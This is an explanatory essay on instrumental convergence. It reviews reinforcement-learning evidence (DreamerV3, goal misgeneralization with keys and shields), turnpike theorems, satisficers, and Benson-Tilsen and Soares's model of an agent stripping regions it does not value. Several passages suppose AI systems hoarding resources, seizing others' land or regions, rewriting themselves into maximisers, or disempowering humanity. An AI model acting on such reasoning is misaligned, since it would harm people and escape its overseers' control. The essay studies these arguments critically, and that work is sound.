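In Minecraft, a player who starts with nothing must gather materials and make a series of tools to reach a diamond. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human examples or a planned series of lessons. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

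DreamerV3 is a planning agent in a fairly literal sense, because it learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and improves its policy by training inside that model. Each imagined sequence lasts only 16 steps, and a separate network, the critic, estimates the reward after that. When the agent plays, it follows the trained policy without searching ahead.

The rewards were sparse: in each game, an agent received 1 point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log and a wooden plank to an iron pickaxe and a diamond. DreamerV3 therefore fails the simplest version of the fair test, because most of the materials in the chain had their own reward.

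However, the reward still provides some useful evidence, because only the first item of each kind earned a point, while the recipes need several. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, so the second and third ingots are valuable only because they lead to the pickaxe. A furnace takes eight cobblestones and a stone pickaxe takes three more, but only one of these eleven earns a point. The agent had to learn to collect the extra ingots and cobblestones in order to craft other items.

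The intermediate rewards also made up for DreamerV3's fairly short horizon. Its discount factor was γ = 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 5% of its full value, and one 2,000 steps away for about 0.25%. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). If only the diamond had been rewarded, an agent with this discount factor would have had almost no incentive to pick up its first log.

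Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 discovers diamonds reliably, while *TransDreamerV3* (2025) says it solves the task only occasionally. These claims can both be right, because Hafner and colleagues measured how many of the trained agents ever found a diamond, and an agent can find one eventually while failing in most of its games.

The 2025 work on scalable world models introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task from a fixed set of recorded play, without practising in the game. The researchers divided the task into smaller ones, such as gathering materials and making tools, and attached a reward to each. This is a sensible way to build a capable agent, but it provides even less evidence about whether the agent would have chosen those subgoals on its own.

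### One goal or many

AlphaZero provides the cleanest evidence that a program can learn to value resources when its only reward is for winning. It doesn't show that agents with different goals value the same resources. Evidence from the other games mostly has the same limit, because programs that all play to win have the same goal, however strong they are.

Games are also an unusual sample of environments. A StarCraft map has minerals because its designers wanted players to need them, and they set the prices and distances so that neither mining nor fighting is enough by itself. A program that discovers the minerals' value has learned something the designers put there. This supports premise 1 for that game, but it is poor evidence about how often useful resources occur elsewhere.

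The small StarCraft tasks reward agents for different objectives within the same game, such as reaching a marked spot, defeating enemies or building marines. But each task has its own map and starting units, and the marine task also restricts what the agent can do. In the marked-spot task, the agent has no base from which to build an economy, so its failure to mine doesn't show that minerals are useless for its goal.

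*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on a huge variety of games in XLand, DeepMind's set of computer-generated 3D worlds. The training system kept changing the mix of tasks in response to the agents' behaviour. The agents developed some habits that were useful across many tasks, including tasks they hadn't trained on. They experimented with their surroundings, appeared to recognise when they had succeeded, and cooperated more with other agents that were competent.

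Experimenting provides information, which is useful for many goals and comes close to being a resource. The XLand agents are some evidence that learning on many tasks can produce methods that are useful for many goals, without a special reward for each method. But they don't show that agents gather anything they can store and later use up. A better test would put tools or fuel in the same worlds, give no reward for holding them, and include tasks where they are useless.

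Another explanation for the shared habits is that the same neural network plays all the tasks, so a habit that helps with many of them may carry over to others where it does nothing. If such an agent collected fuel on every task, it might do so because fuel was useful for each goal, or because fuel was useful for most of them and the network hadn't learned the exceptions. Training a separate agent for each goal in the same worlds would help distinguish these explanations.

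## Gathering a resource as a means and as an end

A network that collects fuel on a task where fuel is useless may be acting on a value it learned on other tasks. A planner that derives every step from its final goal wouldn't collect the fuel, because none of its steps would need it. But most trained programs store estimates of how good each situation is instead of deriving every step from the goal. Such a program can start gathering a resource as a means to a reward and keep gathering it after it no longer brings the reward.

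### How a key acquires value

Suppose an agent picks up a key, reaches a chest one step later and opens it one step after that. Only opening the chest earns a reward, and that reward is 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the state just after the agent picks up the key has a value of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, although picking up the key earns no reward.

The agent can learn this number by trial and error. In one common method, it adds the reward for the current state to γ times its estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the current state part of the way towards that total. In the table, every estimate starts at zero and moves halfway towards the total at each update. Once the estimates have settled, somebody empties the chest, so opening it earns nothing.

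| | Picking up the key | Reaching the chest | Opening the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many runs | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Empty chest, run 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Empty chest, run 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| Empty chest, run 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |

Value spreads backwards from the chest, so the key is the last to gain or lose value. For two runs after somebody empties the chest, the estimate for the key doesn't change, because the agent updates it from another estimate that is still out of date.

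This agent is still learning, so it will eventually stop fetching the key. If its developers had ended training before the chest was empty, the estimate would have stayed at 0.81. Neural networks can also make the mistake in situations that did not occur in training, because they estimate values from features, such as the number of keys the agent holds. If more keys always meant more reward during training, the network would have had no chance to learn the exceptions.

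### Too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a mistake of this kind in a game that Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It earns a reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key, but nothing for picking up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and this ratio was reversed in the test mazes.

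The number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. With 5 keys and 10 chests, every key is useful, so an agent can do well by hunting for keys and opening chests along the way. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the trained agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

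Collecting extra keys only delayed the agent in opening chests. This barely reduced the discounted reward it was trained on, since the discount factor was 0.999 and a detour of 20 steps takes about 2% off a chest's reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it encountered keys more often than it opened chests. They compare this to people's taste for rich food, which evolution favoured because it helped our ancestors leave descendants.

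In another game, they examined the agent's learned values directly. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The agent had learned to value the end of the level, which merely coincided with the reward during training.

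The keys-and-chests agent didn't learn during the test, so its behaviour fits two explanations. It may have wrongly estimated that more keys would lead to more open chests, or it may have had keys as a final goal. If it could still learn, an agent with the wrong estimate would stop collecting after enough useless keys, while one with keys as a final goal would continue.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They also added some of these key-rich mazes to the training. Ordinary training, which draws mazes from a fixed mix, produced agents that collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich.

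They also proved that including a small share of key-rich mazes in training may not be enough to remove the habit. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes are key-rich. An agent that does as badly as possible in those mazes and perfectly in the rest loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore leave the habit unchanged.

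A different method concentrates training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, the most flexible version of the method largely prevented the mistake, even when only one maze in 100,000 was key-rich. The same version did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best score from the agent's own past results. Chests are scarce in key-rich mazes, so the agent rarely scored well there by luck, and the low estimates that resulted understated its shortfall.

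### Shields and trees

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a similar result with shields. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. A shield destroyed the next monster to hit the agent but earned no points. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters early on, yet kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had also played on after the monsters were gone, and they collected shields then no more often than an agent moving at random.

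The same researchers trained an agent to harvest trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent became good at chopping before it learned to hold back, so it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time. It later learned to leave the trees alone when few remained. This is a different mistake, because chopping itself earned the reward. The agent placed too little value on the resource, which was the stock of standing trees.

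### Does broad training prevent the mistake?

The original keys-and-chests agent dates from 2021, and the shield and tree agents date from 2022. Each had learned only one game. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad accepts that such an agent might come to collect keys for their own sake. He doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would do so, because he expects wider experience to make these errors rarer, as it does in people. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be "an inefficient and suboptimal strategy".

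The answer is evidence that the model understood the game, but not that it would have played well. A person can know that she has saved enough money and still find it hard to stop saving. A better test would be to put a broadly trained model in the game, reward it for opening chests where keys are scarce, and then observe what it does where keys are plentiful.

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments tested a broadly trained system, a 280-billion-parameter language model called Gopher. They showed it ten example conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" Asking questions is a means of getting information, but Gopher asked even when there was nothing to find out. However, it learned this behaviour from the examples in its prompt, not from rewards, and it is far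 less capable than current models.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learned values survive further training. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of the agents again with a different object. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents were small and moved through mazes, so the results don't settle Thorstad's doubt about broadly trained systems.

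The agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. They came to value a feature that both objects shared even more, and then learned to value the second object's other feature much less. In this part of the study, the second round of mazes contained only the second object, so an agent lost nothing by still valuing the first. A program that learned to value money on its first tasks might likewise keep valuing it if later training never penalized this.

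Thorstad is probably right that broad training helps, but it has to include situations in which the resource is useless. The 100,000 mazes that Langosco and colleagues used didn't help, because chests outnumbered keys in all of them. Adding mazes with more keys than chests is easy, but tasks on which extra money or computing power is useless may be harder to find, since these resources help with so many things.

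If training gives an agent a lasting preference for resources, the agent may gather them whether or not they help with its other goals. Its developers would have made resources part of its final goal by accident, whereas this was deliberate for the StarCraft agents that were rewarded for their score. Seeing an agent hoard resources therefore doesn't by itself confirm the four-premise argument.

### The cook who needs cocoa

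When a resource remains only a means, the final goal limits what an agent should do to get it. The keys-and-chests agent, for instance, would have had no reason to collect more keys than there were chests. In January 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that instrumental goals generally carry such implicit limits, including limits on damage to other things the agent needs.

Their first example is a cook whose only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake. He doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But he has no cocoa, so he first has to get some, and while he does, he cares about the oven. If he wrecks it or smashes the eggs in his hurry to get the cocoa, he can't bake the cake.

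The cook faces more limits in a restaurant. Suppose his final goal is the restaurant's long-term success, and the cake is just one customer's order. He doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need. He also works alongside other cooks, so if he uses some of the eggs, he puts the rest where his colleagues will look for them, or tells them where they are.

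Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, so a cook who cared only about his own cake might grab them all at the start. A cook who cares about the restaurant leaves them free for the others, also because many plans need them. He may even clean an extra counter if he is the best person to do it.

A reader of the argument suggested thinking of these limits as prices inside a single plan. Suppose a counter would add $20 to the restaurant's takings that evening if one cook used it for a cake, and $30 if another cook used it. The first cook should leave it free, because using it would cost the restaurant $10. This works because both cooks are trying to increase the same takings.

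Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the idea to AI. They suggest building a system with no final goal, which would treat everything it does as a subgoal and avoid interfering with the subgoals that most agents share. Such a system might be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it or shut it down.

### Limits that protect only colleagues

The researcher Max Harms replied that the cooks in the example all want the restaurant to succeed. Agents that know they share an aim have a reason to coordinate and to make their actions easy to follow, so the example doesn't show that a cook would avoid harming people who don't share that aim. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the cook might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms expected an AI without a final goal to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason why it would respect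 agents with other aims.

The defence is that the AI would build these things only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would let others use them. But somebody still has to decide whose plans count. As another reader pointed out, a cook's limits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, because nearly all cooks want clean counters and sealed jars, which are bad for nearly all cockroaches. Harms's reply therefore defeats the general version of the claim, though the limits remain plausible among agents that share a final goal.

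An absolute rule against interfering with colleagues' work would forbid a restaurant from closing for a month to enlarge its kitchen, because the closure stops every cook's work, even though closing may be right. Harms thought fixed constraints would tend either to paralyse an agent or to leave loopholes. He preferred an agent that stops and checks with the people it works for when an action looks hard to reverse.

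tailcalled, who explained shared subgoals by the subtasks that different tasks have in common, objected that the argument breaks down in law enforcement and warfare. When an agent has adversaries, each of its subgoals has to withstand their attempts to defeat it. Leaving the eggs in a predictable place helps the other cooks, but it also helps a thief. An army that left its fuel unguarded and told everyone where it was would soon have none. Agents with unrelated goals can also become adversaries, simply because they need the same supplies.

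One reader answered that an AI could still do useful work where it has few opponents, such as AI safety research. tailcalled accepted that AI systems can already write about such subjects safely, but thought nobody could learn to make them handle human conflicts well without involving them in some.

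## How much to gather and when to spend it

The cook holds back because he values things besides the cocoa. But even an agent that values only one thing can gather too much, because gathering takes time, can go wrong, and may bring in more than the agent can use for its goal. These limits are easy to calculate for a small farm.

Suppose three farmers each start with one unit of grain. One wants to make flour, another beer and the third paper. Each season, a farmer can either replant her grain, which doubles it, or turn it into her product, with each unit of grain making one unit of product. If each wants as much of her product as possible after ten seasons, all three replant every season and end up with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units of grain to convert. Until they convert it, someone watching the fields couldn't tell which farmer wants which product.

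### Turnpike theorems

The farmers agree so completely partly because they can store only one thing. Suppose the farmer also has hens and can use one unit of grain and one hen together in any of three ways. Whatever she doesn't use keeps until next season.

| Use of one grain and one hen | Stock a season later |
|---|---|
| Balanced farming | 2 grain, 2 hens |
| Everything for hens | 3 hens |
| Everything for grain | 3 grain |

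A farmer who starts with one of each and wants hens does best with balanced farming for nine seasons, which gives her 512 of each. In the tenth season she puts everything into hens and ends with 1,536. If she chose the second row in the first season, she would have three hens, no grain and no way to breed more. A farmer who wants grain does the same for nine seasons and differs only in the tenth.

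Economists call results of this kind turnpike theorems. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published an early one in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). Samuelson explained the name in his 1970 Nobel lecture with the example of driving from Boston to Los Angeles, which is fastest if you get onto a major highway quickly and leave it only near the end. Similarly, a country with a twenty-year plan may do best to move early to the mix of capital that grows fastest, and turn towards its final goal late. As the horizon gets longer, the share of time that the best path spends close to that mix approaches 100%.

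The proof works by putting prices on the goods. Let a hen and a unit of grain each be worth 1. Balanced farming then doubles the value of the stock every season, while the other two uses raise it by half at most, which is three quarters of what doubling would give. A plan that lasts T seasons and spends k of them entirely on other uses therefore ends with a stock worth no more than

2 × 2ᵀ × (3/4)ᵏ.

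Balanced farming to the end would give 2ᵀ hens, so the best plan for hens must give at least that many. This requires 2 × (3/4)ᵏ ≥ 1, so k can't be more than 2, however many seasons there are.

Radner (1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, proved that the best paths stay close to the path of fastest balanced growth except for a limited number of periods, and that this number doesn't depend on the length of the plan. The theorem needs several assumptions:

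- Only the final stock matters to the planner.
- The economy is closed and has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles every output.
- The planner's score for the final stock is homogeneous, which means that scaling the whole stock up by some factor always improves the score in the same proportion. The planner never has enough.
- At the right prices, only one mix of activities breaks even and every other mix makes a loss.

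Radner considered the last two the most restrictive. McKenzie (1963), in *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, showed that when several mixes break even, the best paths approach a set of mixes that includes the fastest-growing one, and that further conditions are needed to bring them to a single path.

The turnpike theorem is in one way a stronger argument for convergence than counting goals, because it covers every final objective that meets its conditions and so doesn't require a definition of "most" goals. It also predicts that agents with different aims should look alike in the middle of a long plan and differ near the end. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions turnpike theory as related work, describing it as the study of how some paths of accumulation are more likely to be optimal.

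But the assumptions exclude most of what could stop an agent from gathering. The planner has no rivals, faces no risk, never runs out of land, and always wants more. The fast-growing stock must also be useful for the planner's goal, and a farmer who wants an ancient oak gains little from owning many hens. Later turnpike theorems allow the planner to consume something every period. Planners in those models tend to approach a steady stock instead of growing it as fast as possible, and the size of that stock depends on how patient they are.

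### Risk and delay

In the farm example with only grain, suppose that blight destroys everything in the ground with probability p each season, but that products are safe once made. Replanting turns each unit into 2(1 − p) units on average, so a farmer who values every unit equally should replant only if p is below one half. If the risk is 60%, she should make her single unit of flour immediately. If it is 10%, she should replant all ten times, for an average of 357 units, although she has a 65% chance of ending up with nothing.

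Few people would farm like that, because the first sack of flour matters more to them than the thousandth. Suppose each doubling of the stock is worth the same to a farmer, so its value rises with the logarithm of its size. She would never plant everything if there were any risk, since no harvest could make up for losing it all. If p is below one half, her best plan is to plant a share of 1 − 2p each season and keep the rest in the barn. At a 10% risk, she plants 80%. If blight strikes in one season out of ten, she ends with about 40 units, while the farmer who planted everything has none.

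Both farmers stop planting at the same level of risk. A small bet on favourable terms is worth taking for anyone who still wants more. Diminishing returns therefore make an agent gather more slowly and carefully, but they don't by themselves make it stop.

Impatience works much like risk. If each season of delay multiplies the value of the product by a discount factor γ, a farmer who values every unit equally should wait another season when

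2γ(1 − p) > 1.

Neither a 30% risk nor a discount factor of 0.7 would stop the farmer on its own, but together they do, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98, which is less than 1. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for environments without chance: an agent's best policy can depend on its discount factor only if the environment can make it choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, as the farm does every season.

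If the inequality holds and there is no deadline, the farmer has no best plan. Whenever she plans to stop, one more season would be better, but if she never stops she never makes any flour. Growth slows down, however, and this gives her a best time to stop. Suppose her field takes only 16 units of seed. Once she has more than that, each season adds 16 units however much is in the barn, so the percentage gain shrinks as her stock grows. With no blight and γ = 0.9, she should stop when another season would add less than about 11%, which happens at 144 units. At γ = 0.99 she should continue to 1,584. Patience therefore has a large effect on how much an agent gathers, even among agents that want the same thing and know the same methods.

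### Deadlines

A deadline forces an agent to stop gathering in time to use what it has gathered. Suppose a miller and a brewer both replant their grain to grow more, and that flour takes no time to make but beer takes two seasons to brew. With ten seasons and a field of unlimited size, the miller replants ten times and the brewer eight, so they act alike for the first eight seasons. If both have only two seasons, the brewer must start brewing at once while the miller replants twice, so their plans share no steps.

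The same reasoning applies to an agent that must build a machine before it can gather anything, because time spent building the machine leaves less time to use it. We should therefore expect less convergence among agents with urgent tasks, unless the resource becomes useful very quickly.

### A goal of eight units

So far every farmer has wanted as much as possible. A farmer who needs only eight sacks of flour can stop after three seasons, when she has exactly eight units of grain. The other 1,016 units she could grow would be worth nothing to her.

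This assumes that every unit turns out well. If each works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, eight units give her eight good sacks only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. With 16 units, the chance of at least eight good ones is over 99.99%. So she gathers twice what her modest-sounding goal seems to need. The last column shows the highest risk of total loss that she should accept for another season.

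| Stock | Chance of eight good sacks | Risk worth taking to double it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0 | any risk short of certain loss |
| 8 units | 43% | up to 57% |
| 16 units | 99.9994% | up to 0.0006% |

When she is below her target, she takes bigger risks than the farmer who values every unit equally, who never accepts a risk above 50%. A limited goal doesn't make an agent cautious when it has too little. Once she passes the target, her willingness to take risks drops sharply within a single season.

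People who worry about AI often argue that limited goals don't make an agent safe, because it can always be a little more certain of success. After making eight sacks, the farmer could use spare grain to pay someone to check them, check the scales, and then guard the barn. Each step makes success more likely, so an agent that maximises the probability of success will take it if nothing counts against it.

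This objection is weak because it assumes that nothing counts against waiting another season. A fifth season raises the farmer's chance of success by about six in a million, so a slightly larger chance of a fire, or of a quarrel with a neighbour, outweighs it. Slight impatience does too. If she discounts each season by a factor of 0.99999, she still waits for the fourth but not for the fifth. This is compatible with Tarsney's result that any agent will run some risk for options that widen in every direction, because that risk can be arbitrarily small.

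The objection is stronger when failures have a common cause. If there is a 1% chance that the whole crop is bad, the farmer has at most a 99% chance of success with either 16 units or 16,000. More of the same grain won't help, but a second variety of seed or a barn in another valley could be worth a risk of nearly 1%. An agent that isn't sure how its plans might fail can therefore have reason to keep a much wider margin than the first calculation suggests, made up of different kinds of resources. And for an agent with something like Bostrom's self-reproducing space probe, one launch might be enough to gather everything it would ever gather, so even a gain of six in a million could be worth having. The limited goal then gives little protection, though it gives a good deal in ordinary conditions, where the agent faces rivals, delays and accidents.

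### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This can mean two things. A farmer whose goal is capped at eight sacks gets no value from a ninth, but still maximises her chance of getting eight. A farmer with a threshold accepts any plan that scores well enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. Only the second farmer has a reason to stop seeking certainty even when she could improve her chances without giving anything up.

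*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) uses the second meaning. Its example is an agent that is content with an expected nine paperclips, and so can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Oddly, a gamble that almost always fails can meet a threshold on the expected amount, as one of Armstrong's readers pointed out with a more extreme gamble than the one here. If the risk of blight is 35%, replanting ten times gives an average of 13.8 units, which satisfies a farmer who wants an expected eight but leaves her with nothing almost 99% of the time. A farmer with a capped goal would stop after three seasons and have a 27% chance of eight.

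Armstrong's main worry is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser of the same quantity does at least as well on average, except where others punish agents for being maximisers. A reader, BruceyB, gave an example where becoming a maximiser is the only way to reach the threshold. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. A game show tosses a coin, and if she loses she gets eight. If she wins she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. She knows that if she stays a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5. Becoming a maximiser would make her hold out for ten, which raises the expected total to nine.

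The example works because Sally's old way of choosing falls short of her target. Another reader observed that a satisficer that already expects to do well enough has no need to change. It may also have a reason not to, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, while a modest request might succeed. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also meet the threshold, so the agent might do it anyway. That is possible, but it shows only that the threshold allows the change.

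How much a satisficer gathers therefore depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. With no blight and no faulty units, the farmer has eleven plans, from making flour immediately to replanting ten times. Eight of them give her at least the eight units she needs, and seven of those give her more. She will probably gather too much if she picks an acceptable plan at random, but exactly enough if she takes the one that finishes soonest.

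Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, generalise the point about random choice. They argue that an agent can tend to seek power without maximising, as long as changing its goal can redirect its choice from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. This is true of many decision rules, including some that choose badly. The result doesn't apply to a rule that picks the same action whatever the goal, but an agent with such a rule would be of little use. Their theorems concern how many settings of a rule favour the larger set, so they don't exclude a satisficer designed to prefer the quickest or least disruptive plan.

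A satisficer could also leave something dangerous behind. One of Armstrong's readers thought the agent might build a helper to gather resources for it, and that this was a bigger practical problem than the agent changing itself. The farmer, for example, might set up a machine that replants grain without limit, then collect her eight sacks and go home while the machine keeps running.

### When the gain outweighs a scruple

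An agent with several goals has to weigh gathering more of a resource, such as grain, against the other things it cares about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* introduces the term "rapid swamping" for a goal so strong that an achievable amount of success at it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

The farm shows how a long horizon can produce a small version of this. The farmer's own field still takes only 16 units of seed, so over ten seasons she can reach 112 units on her own land, or 1,024 if she seizes her neighbours' land. Suppose she values each unit equally and counts the harm to her neighbours as a loss of 500 units. With the same values, she leaves their land alone if she has nine seasons, when seizing it would gain her 416 units, but takes it if she has ten, when it would gain her 912.

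A farmer who needs eight sacks never faces this temptation, because her own field already gives her all but six millionths of the certainty she could have. Nor does a farmer whose concern for her neighbours grows fast enough with the amount of land she would take. Thorstad accepts that training may leave AI systems with somewhat wrong goals, but argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect errors large enough for rapid swamping. The example suggests checking more than the size of the error, because a scruple of fixed weight that holds in every short task can still fail in a longer one if the agent's main goal has no upper limit.

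## A model in which an agent strips regions it does not value

The farmer with ten seasons seizes her neighbours' land because she gives more weight to the extra grain than to the harm she does. In 2016 Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied a general form of this choice, asking when an agent that cares little or nothing about a place would still take resources from it.

### Regions, resources and a final score

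In this model, an agent divides a pool of resources among separate regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. At every step it chooses one action in each region. It can always halt, which needs no resources. An action changes the state of its own region and may use up resources or bring in new ones. Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool. A distant region is one where the agent's actions have no effect until it has used the resources needed to get there.

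Only the final state of each region counts towards the agent's score. If the regions end in states s₁ to sₙ, the score is

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and the agent follows a strategy with the highest score it can reach. The theorems use three definitions:

- The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in the sum is the same whatever state the region ends in.
- An action is null if it returns nothing that the agent didn't put in.
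- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources the agent put in, and at least one action returns something extra.

Felling trees is a "cheap lunch" for the firewood robot, because the robot needs a saw to do it but still has the saw afterward, along with the wood. Picking up fallen branches doesn't need a saw, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares call it a "free lunch".

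### Three theorems

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region H, and its best strategy leaves unused the resources that a cheap lunch in H would need. By Theorem 1, at least one optimal strategy then includes a non-null action in H. Adding the lunch to the best strategy leaves the agent with every resource it was using elsewhere, so the other regions end up as before. Since the agent is indifferent to what happens in H, the new strategy is also optimal. This shows only that the agent may take something from H, since leaving H alone scores just as well. But anyone who wants to be sure that the agent will leave H alone has to rule out every such lunch.

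Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without new resources from H. Suppose a cheap lunch in H would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores v, and that the lunch and the plan don't need the same resources at the same time. By Theorem 2, if v is greater than u, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in H.

For the proof, let c be the fixed score the agent gets from H. A strategy with only null actions in H brings nothing out of H to use elsewhere, so it scores at most u + c. Eating the lunch and following the better plan scores v + c, which is more. So no strategy that takes nothing from H is optimal.

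Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about H. Let Δ be the difference in score between the best and worst states H could end in. The lunch can't cost the agent more than Δ, so the conclusion still holds if

v > u + Δ.

The farmer's scruple works this way, with Δ equal to the 500 units she counts against seizing the land. The condition holds when she has ten seasons but not nine. In general, an agent might still take a little from H when the condition fails, doing much less than Δ's worth of damage.

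Picking one apple is a non-null action, and so is swapping a spade for a basket of apples, because in both cases the agent gets something it didn't put in. Theorems 2 and 3 therefore imply only that the agent will get something out of H, not that it will strip H or steal from anyone. How much it takes depends on what H contains and how much more the agent can use.

### A universe of eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this in a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

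In a small example, the world has two regions of four bits each. People live in region H, which starts as 1 0 1 0 and which the agent does not value. Region V starts as 0 0 0 0, and each 1 there earns the agent a point. The agent starts with no energy. Using V alone, it can burn two bits and set the other two to 1, for 2 points. If it burns all four bits in H, it has enough energy to set all of V to 1, for 4 points. No other plan scores 4, so every optimal strategy burns all of H.

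Now let each 1 in H earn w points.

| Value of w | H at the end | V at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 1 X 1 X | 1 1 1 X | 3 + 2w |
| above 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 X X X | 1 + 4w |

Leaving H alone would score 2 + 2w, which is never the best result. A 0 in H adds nothing to the score, so the agent either burns it for energy or spends resources to turn it into a 1. As w rises, the agent switches from burning H to rearranging it. If the residents want 1 0 1 0, none of the three outcomes gives them that.

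Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent won't leave H alone whatever its values are. That is too strong, because it depends on an agent that counts 1s. Suppose the agent instead earned w points for each bit in H that kept its starting value. For any w above 1/2, it would then leave all four bits as they are and make do with 2 points from V. (This might not please the residents either, since such an agent would have a reason to stop them from changing anything.)

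### How far the premises hold

The proofs combine a plan in H with a plan for the other regions and assume that neither affects the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that physics has no such boundaries. Suppose that burning a bit in H also turned one of V's remaining bits into an X. The agent could then get at most 2 points with or without H, so it would have no reason to touch H. Levinstein and Rushing's machine for calculating π is in a similar position if it relies on a working economy for its chips, because stripping the places where people live would cut off its supply.

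Another difficulty is that acquiring resources can use up others first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. But their definition requires every action to return everything the agent put in, so a panel counts only if the agent can build it and recover the energy in one step. This makes the theorems narrower than they need to be, since an agent could well build a panel that takes longer to return the energy. Their model also puts no penalty on delay, because only the final state counts, whereas an agent in a hurry might pass up resources that a patient one would take.

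The agent also always finds the best strategy, and its world is deterministic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could always find the best strategy. They argue that a powerful system that only approximates such an agent would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how. Their model doesn't address whether a particular system would work this out, which is the question raised by premise 4.

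Finally, the agent has no opponent. People in H can appear in the model only as part of the rules that turn the agent's actions into results, and the agent predicts them as it would any other part of its environment. If they resist, taking resources from H may use up more than it yields, in which case it is no longer a cheap lunch. The agent would still know exactly how the fight would go. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would need a different model for rivals of similar strength who also predict the agent's actions.

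### Trade or seizure

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is worse at everything. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a 2007 book on AI and ethics, Hall supposes that you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and he makes 8 doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all 8 doohickeys. You end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, so you save half an hour. Joe saves four hours. Hall infers that AI systems will gain by trading with people even if the systems become much more productive than people.

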